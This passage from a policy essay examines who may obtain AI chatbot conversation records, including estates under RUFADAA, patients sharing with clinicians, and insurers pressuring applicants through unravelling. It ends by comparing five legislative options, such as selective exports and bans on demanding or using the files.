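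The original 2014 version of the model law gave executors the content unless the dead person had objected. It "imploded in state legislative halls" after NetChoice (2018) and its allies objected on privacy grounds. NetChoice is a trade group whose members included Google, Facebook and Yahoo. Its *Decedent Information* now states that fiduciaries can see content only when the deceased expressly allowed it, which omits the court order.

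RUFADAA takes its definition of content from the federal privacy statute that includes the Stored Communications Act, which may not cover chatbots. According to the drafters' comments, anything outside the federal protection is also outside RUFADAA's definition.

| If federal law treats the chat as | What the executor gets by default | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| A protected communication | The catalogue | The user's consent or a court order |
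| Some other digital record | The conversation itself | The user's prohibition or a court order |

Stronger federal protection against police and litigants also makes it harder for a family to get the chats. On Pfefferkorn's reading, prompts and replies are protected content, so Soelberg's estate would need his consent or a court order. Colorado Lawyer expects courts to agree but found no reported decision directly on the point. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases was not persuaded that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If more judges take that view, executors could argue that OpenAI must hand over conversations once it receives a death certificate and proof of their appointment.

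Triage Cancer's *Estate Planning State Laws*, a guide for patients, says Connecticut allows access to private messages only with the user's explicit authorisation. Few people leave one, and Soelberg's posts are a poor substitute. He was deluded when he chose to make hours of conversation public, so that choice is weak evidence that he wanted people to read the rest. A court order is more promising. RUFADAA lets the company insist on a court finding, for instance that disclosure is reasonably necessary to administer the estate. Lyons could argue that she cannot pursue the estate's claim against OpenAI without the evidence. *Beyond the Grave*, a law review article on executors' access, argues that courts should grant access to content more readily in several situations.

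Adams's executor, a bank, cannot use RUFADAA to get the chats because Adams was not the user. It has to rely on discovery or the cooperation of her killer's estate.

An executor who obtains the records may still find them incomplete. RUFADAA does not require companies to disclose anything the user deleted, even if they could still recover it, on the theory that the user did not want anyone to see it. If Soelberg had deleted a conversation before he died, OpenAI could leave it out of the copy it gave his estate. A court could still order OpenAI to produce the conversation in the lawsuit if it had survived.

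### When the company holds evidence about itself

OpenAI relied on one dead user's full chat history and allegedly withheld another's. This may be because the Raines already had their son's chats and had put them in dispute by suing, while Adams's estate represents someone who never had the account. That would not explain the alleged refusal to Soelberg's own estate. OpenAI appears to have had no published policy on dead users' chats when the bank sued, so outsiders could not check whether it was following a rule or deciding case by case.

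Federal law may not have prevented OpenAI from cooperating. Massachusetts's highest court held that the Stored Communications Act does not stop a provider from voluntarily giving a dead user's emails to his estate, according to Lexplug's *Ajemian v. Yahoo, Inc.* The ruling does not require disclosure, and it does not bind courts in California or Connecticut.

The dead user's privacy should still count. He may have written about an affair, a child's illness or his dislike of the relative who is now asking for the file, and the people he mentioned are often still alive. When technology companies made this privacy argument about email in 2014, they had little to hide, because a dead man's inbox rarely showed that the email service had harmed him. But half of a ChatGPT transcript is the output of OpenAI's product, so if OpenAI withholds it, the family cannot tell whether the company is protecting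 the user or itself.

A judge should therefore decide. When the company learns of a death and a likely claim, it should preserve the account, including anything recently deleted. If it objects to releasing the chats, a judge can read them in private and release what is relevant to the death. RUFADAA already allows this kind of private review when an executor's request for part of an account is too burdensome. Judge Stein took a similar approach in the New York Times case. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, the National Law Review reports, but allowed disclosure with safeguards. Because Soelberg's identity is publicly known, the useful safeguard in his case would be a limit on who may read the chats.

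The company should also have to give the estate the full record before using any of it in its own defence. Without that rule, it could quote the hundred times its chatbot recommended help and withhold the rest by citing the user's privacy.

Users could spare their families much of this argument if companies asked them in advance who should receive their records. RUFADAA gives top priority, ahead of a will, to a choice made through a company's own online tool, provided the user can change it at any time. Google has offered such a tool, Inactive Account Manager, since 2013. It lets people choose who receives their data if they stop using their accounts. A similar tool for chatbots could let the sleepless man share the conversations about his health with his psychiatrist while keeping those about his sister's divorce private.

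## The argument for a right to hand over records, and the objections

Hardly anyone disputes that the sleepless man may turn his phone round and show his psychiatrist what he typed. People disagree about whether OpenAI should have to help him do more than that. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Transcripts can hold information that a professional needs and cannot otherwise get.
2. The patient has the best claim to decide who sees it.
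3. The existing means of sharing are inadequate.
4. Lawmakers and companies can keep the added risks below the benefits.

If all four are true, companies should have to support sharing. No organisation appears to defend the whole argument. Winters and colleagues come close, since their model bill would give users a right to their logs. *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, a Tech Policy Press article from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), urges developers to start building transfer tools immediately, beginning with conversation histories, but DTI takes no position on whether the law should require them.

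### Need, control and the means of sharing

The obvious objection to the premise about need is that a professional can simply ask the patient. In the published cases, clinicians learned most of what shaped treatment from patients, relatives and their own examinations. Supporters of sharing can point to DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, which found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. But DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot, and the 32% figure combines keeping something from a doctor with keeping it from a colleague, which is very different.

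The premise is more likely to hold in legal disputes. If the man complains that ChatGPT told him to stop his medicine, his lawyer can't get its exact words by questioning him, because he won't remember them. The benefit to clinical care is plausible but untested, so it can justify a cheap duty on companies more easily than an expensive one.

Others may also claim a say in whether the patient shares his records. His sister has an interest in the pages about her divorce, and OpenAI's model wrote half the conversation. The company's claim is weak. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, observes that the company with the fullest record "bears the least obligation to the people who generated" it. His sister's claim justifies removing passages about her, but not letting her decide whether his psychiatrist reads about his sleep.

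Surveys suggest that users care about being asked. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 US ChatGPT users to rate 30 short scenarios each, in which someone had shared their conversations with an organisation. The scenarios varied in seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the appropriateness of sharing at 37.6 on average. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the rating by about four points, compared with asking for consent in advance. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency made no detectable difference.

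The four-point effect is small, and none of the scenarios involved a patient giving chat records to his own doctor. Still, the result supports leaving the decision to the patient, and it doesn't support a law letting doctors read chats by default.

Patients who let a professional read their AI conversations may not want the professional to keep a copy. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Liu and colleagues of 846 Chinese adults about mental health information from consultations with a language model. Their willingness to let someone see this information depended strongly on consent and confidentiality, and fell sharply if the recipient would store it or pass it on. A sharing tool should therefore ask patients separately whether a professional may read the records and whether the professional may keep them on file.

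Companies can dispute the premise that patients lack adequate ways to share their records by pointing out that users can already show their screens, take screenshots and export their data. A phone is good enough for showing ten pages to a psychiatrist in the same room, but an export includes far too much. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared users by their scores on the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire. Mental health accounted for an average of 5.7% of conversations among those who scored 10 or more, a common threshold for probable depression, and 3.1% among the rest. A user at the higher average with 1,000 conversations would have to export 943 others to share the 57 about mental health. Some of the 943, such as those about debts, might matter to a psychiatrist, but most probably would not. The premise therefore mainly supports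 better tools for selecting conversations, although patients who cannot get into their accounts need more than that.

### How easy sharing can turn into pressure

Suppose the law works and any user can get a file of their health conversations within minutes. A man applies for disability insurance, and the insurer offers him a possible discount if he attaches his file. A prospective employer asks whether he would mind sharing it too, since other candidates have. His sister is fighting for custody of her son. Her husband has given the custody evaluator six months of his calm conversations about parenting, and his lawyer asks why she won't do the same.

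Nobody has forced the man or his sister to share anything, but refusing now looks like an admission. Insurers and employers had little reason to ask for records when an export could take a week and arrived mixed with recipes and work emails. This objection is to the premise that lawmakers and companies can keep the risks below the benefits.

The law professor Scott Peppet described the problem long before chatbots were common. In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), he argues that giving people control over their information does not protect them, because "that control is itself the undoing of their privacy". Once people can hand over a record, others can press them to do it. One of his examples is the car insurer Progressive, which offered discounts of up to 25% to drivers who let it monitor their driving. He asks how long it will be before an insurer treats a refusal as an admission of bad driving.

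His argument rests on a result that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached independently in 1981. Suppose sellers know how good their products are and can prove it. A buyer will assume that a product whose seller stays silent is no better than the average of such products, so the seller of the best product speaks up. This lowers the average of the rest, which gives the seller of the next-best product a reason to speak up too. The process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers take silence to mean that the product is the worst.

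The same thing can happen with insurance. Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee apply for the same policy, and their expected costs to the insurer are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The insurer cannot tell them apart unless they reveal their records. Applicants who reveal their records pay their own expected cost, and the rest pay the average expected cost of everyone who has not yet revealed theirs.

| Still silent | Price of staying silent | Who reveals next | What that person then pays |
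|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | Ann | 10 |
| Bob, Cal and Dee | 90 ÷ 3 = 30 | Bob | 20 |
| Cal and Dee | 70 ÷ 2 = 35 | Cal | 30 |
| Dee | 40 | Nobody | – |

Dee never reveals anything, but the insurer still learns her expected cost. If none of them had been able to share, each would have paid 25, and the insurer would have collected the same total of 100. With sharing, Ann pays 15 less and Bob 5 less, while Cal pays 5 more and Dee 15 more.

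Consent is not enough to show that the option to share a record is good for the person who consents. Cal reveals his record voluntarily, to avoid paying 35, and still ends up worse off than if nobody could have shared.

The process can stop early if sharing is costly. Suppose revealing a record costs each applicant 6, counting effort and lost privacy. Ann and Bob still reveal theirs, but doing so would cost Cal 36 in total, so he stays silent and pays 35. If the cost is 12, only Ann reveals her record, and if it is 16, nobody does. A law that improves the inadequate means of sharing lowers this cost, and the more it does so, the more pressure it is likely to put on applicants to share.

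### Where chat records differ from the model

In the model, the insurer can easily check what applicants reveal. In practice, anyone can edit an export, and no company appears to sign them, so a file of cheerful messages would prove little about Ann. An insurer that understood this would have little reason to reward her for sharing or to penalise the others for staying silent. Signed exports would help a patient prove his case in court, but they would also weaken this protection and could help an insurer pressure him.

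People often have innocent reasons for not sharing chat records. In the standard example from economics, a seller has a closed crate of oranges. Peppet describes research showing that unravelling can fail if the seller may not know how many oranges are inside and cannot prove that he doesn't know. He doubted that this would protect people much, because insurers know that applicants know what they eat. But many applicants have never discussed their health with a chatbot or have deleted the conversations, and they would find it hard to prove that they have nothing to share.

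A buyer can also count oranges, but there is no agreed way to score a transcript. Someone who writes frankly about a bad month may be coping better than someone who writes nothing. Peppet cites a study of salad dressings sold before US law required nutrition labels. Makers of low-fat dressings listed the fat content and makers of fattier ones did not, perhaps because shoppers could not tell how much fat an unlabelled bottle contained. But insurers are more sophisticated than shoppers, and software that turned 4,000 messages into a risk score would give them a scale, even if a crude one.

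Social norms may reduce some of the pressure to share records. At US colleges that made SAT scores optional, applicants with the best scores submitted them, but women and Black applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that people in these groups may have shared the belief that the test was unfair. A shared belief that decent employers don't ask to see people's chats could have a similar effect. Peppet expects norms to be weaker where the information is worth money.

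As long as exports are so easy to edit, insurance applicants probably won't all end up revealing their chats. The danger is greatest where the recipient can legally act on what it learns. US health insurers mostly cannot base premiums on an applicant's health, but life and disability insurers generally can.

In a custody dispute, the evaluator compares only two parents and can question both about what they wrote. She can wonder what the sister is hiding without calculating an average, so the pressure to hand over records doesn't depend on the model's calculations.

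### Rules against asking, telling and using

A law can forbid an insurer or employer to ask for a record. Around 2012, some US employers asked job applicants for their Facebook passwords. Maryland banned the practice, and many other states followed. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime for an employer to require applicants to use their right of access to obtain certain records and hand them over. That ban covers health records only if they were made by or on behalf of a health professional, so it probably would not cover a chatbot transcript.

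Peppet considers such bans weak because people with good records will volunteer them. If the law forbids the insurer to ask for Ann's file, she can still attach it to her application, and the process begins as before. A law could forbid her to offer it, but this would remove the freedom that supporters of sharing want to protect. Peppet adds that banning people from disclosing facts about themselves would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

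Peppet prefers rules against using the information. If the insurer has to ignore Ann's file, she gains nothing by sending it, and all four applicants pay 25. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which Congress considered for more than a decade before passing, takes this approach to genetic information in health insurance and employment. Peppet expects companies to resist such rules, along with people who have favourable records, like Ann and Bob, because they would lose their discounts.

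A ban on use could not apply to courts in the same way, because judges sometimes need the evidence. But a legislature could tell family courts to draw no conclusion from a parent's refusal to volunteer her AI conversations, just as judges in criminal trials already tell juries not to hold a defendant's silence against him. The other parent could still ask the judge to order her to hand over particular conversations, but would have to explain why they mattered.

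Some people avoid pressure by having nothing to hand over. Peppet mentions a proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they could not open. Nobody could then hold a president's refusal to release his diary against him. Temporary chats and deletion give ordinary users similar protection, so a right to export records should not oblige companies to keep conversations that users want erased.

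### Whether people would confide less

If people expect a professional, an insurer or a court to read their chats, they may tell the chatbot less, and some might then get no help at all. This chilling effect would add to the risks. Over time, it would also weaken the premise about need, because guarded conversations contain less that is worth handing over.

Only 25% of respondents to DuckDuckGo's survey knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *A New Survey Highlights Risks of Using AI for Legal Advice* (2025) reports that 51% of AI users said they would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they learned that their chats could be subpoenaed. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would do, and anyone who did see a lawyer as a result might be better off.

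Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, come closest to testing the effect of a sharing option. They recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls and rated, for each, how it would change their willingness to use a chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be.

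Participants preferred controls that let them delete things. Another control let users choose whether their conversations were private or publicly shareable. Its odds of a higher willingness rating were 0.42 times those of the option to delete a conversation. In written answers, 35 participants worried about exposing themselves by accident. One would have preferred a chatbot that could not share conversations at all.

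This does not prove that a sharing option makes people less willing to confide than they would be without one. Kwesi and colleagues report how each control compared with deletion, which was among the most popular. They asked about public sharing, which is much more alarming than sending ten pages to a therapist. The participants were also imagining a chatbot rather than using one while in distress.

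The written answers suggest how a sharing law could avoid some of the harm. Of the 354 participants, 116 said privacy controls, particularly deletion, would let them be more honest, 121 doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both. A law that supported sharing but made deletion harder could therefore make users much less candid.

Participants thought extra login checks protected them about as well as deletion did, but the checks made them less willing to use the chatbot. One participant pointed out that logging in can feel like more effort to someone who is depressed. A company should ask for strong proof of identity when a user sends a record to someone, but not every time the user opens a chat.

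Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested how a chatbot's promise to remember or forget people affects how they feel about opening up to it. Participants talked to a chatbot in two sessions over two days. Some used a version that called itself a friendly stranger and said it would forget them, while others used a "companion" that promised to remember. When the first session was about loneliness and lost relationships, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When it was about hobbies, that difference was no longer significant, and people enjoyed the companion more. The researchers logged the messages in both versions, so participants were responding to what they had been told about the chatbot's memory, not to what was actually stored.

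In an experiment with a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that people censor themselves when they believe organisations are tracking their digital behaviour. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study about reproductive health, nine participants worried that the government could see sensitive conversations, including those about abortion.

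None of these studies measured what people type when they know that a therapist or an insurer may read it. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of new users that they can send their conversations to a professional, then comparing what the two halves write. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to expect that a sharing option would make people somewhat less candid. But much of the danger comes from storing the conversations at all, because, as EFF warns, police and private litigants eventually try to obtain any large store of user data.

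### Five policies compared

Legislators could leave matters as they are or adopt one or more of the other four policies in the table.

| Policy | Whom it helps | Whom it exposes | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave matters as they are | People whom insurers, employers or relatives would otherwise press to share | People who are locked out, or who hand over everything because they cannot select | Nothing new for companies, but patients and clinics lose time |
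| Require readable exports | Patients, and people with a claim against a chatbot company | People whose partner or employer can demand the file | Little, since the largest companies already produce exports |
| Require directed transfer to a named professional | People too ill to handle a file, and recipients who need to trust its source | People whom someone impersonates or pressures | The most, for identity checks, vetting of recipients and secure connections |
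| Limit who may demand or reuse records | Applicants like Cal and Dee, and parents in custody disputes | Applicants like Ann and Bob, who lose their discounts | A moderate amount, mainly for investigations and enforcement |
| Add a privilege | People whose chats would hurt them in court | People who need those chats to prove a claim | Court time spent on disputes, and the loss of some evidence |

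Leaving matters as they are keeps sharing awkward, which protects some people, but unevenly. A determined lawyer in a custody case will put up with a week's delay and a messy file, while a patient who has barely slept may give up.

Readable exports would help most if users could select conversations by subject and date. The wording on the screen matters too, because some participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues misunderstood technical settings. One thought that "local-only processing", which keeps the AI's computations on the user's own device, was for continuing a conversation on another device. Before the man saves or sends anything, a plain message could tell him how many conversations the file contains and that whoever receives it can keep a copy.

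Directed transfer is harder because the company has to know that the user is who he claims to be and that the clinic is real. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists three obstacles to moving personal data: tools that are hard to use, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services. DTI has been piloting a registry to address the lack of trust. Organisations that want to receive data are checked for whether they will store it securely and whether their consent forms honestly describe how they will use it. A psychiatrist who works alone might find these checks burdensome. A legislature could start with hospitals, which already exchange records securely, and require a new request from the patient for every transfer.

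Many proposed limits, such as the restrictions on sales and advertising that Gluck and Fryc list, concern what chatbot companies do with records. Companies' current practices give lawmakers reason to act. Christakis (2026) reports in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. He also found that at least two companies let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down click override a user's choice to keep a whole conversation out of training.

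The federal People-First Chatbot Act would require companies to get adults' affirmative consent before training AI on their chat logs or personal data, MLex reports. It would also stop companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant, according to EPIC. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the act. These provisions would protect the man from his chatbot company, but they would not stop a disability insurer from asking him for his file. A separate ban could stop insurers from using such files, though regulators might struggle to prove that an insurer had secretly used one.

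A privilege would not protect the man from the insurer or the employer either, because he could lawfully give them what they asked for. It might help his sister if the family court respected it, but her husband could claim the same protection for messages about hitting their son.

The case for readable, selective exports is strong enough to justify a law now, because they cost little and let patients check what they are sending. The case for compulsory directed transfer is weaker until someone shows that it helps patients enough to justify the expense. The same law that requires companies to provide exports, or an earlier one, should ban insurers and employers from demanding or using them, because once insurers start giving discounts for clean transcripts, people like Ann and Bob will have a reason to fight the ban.
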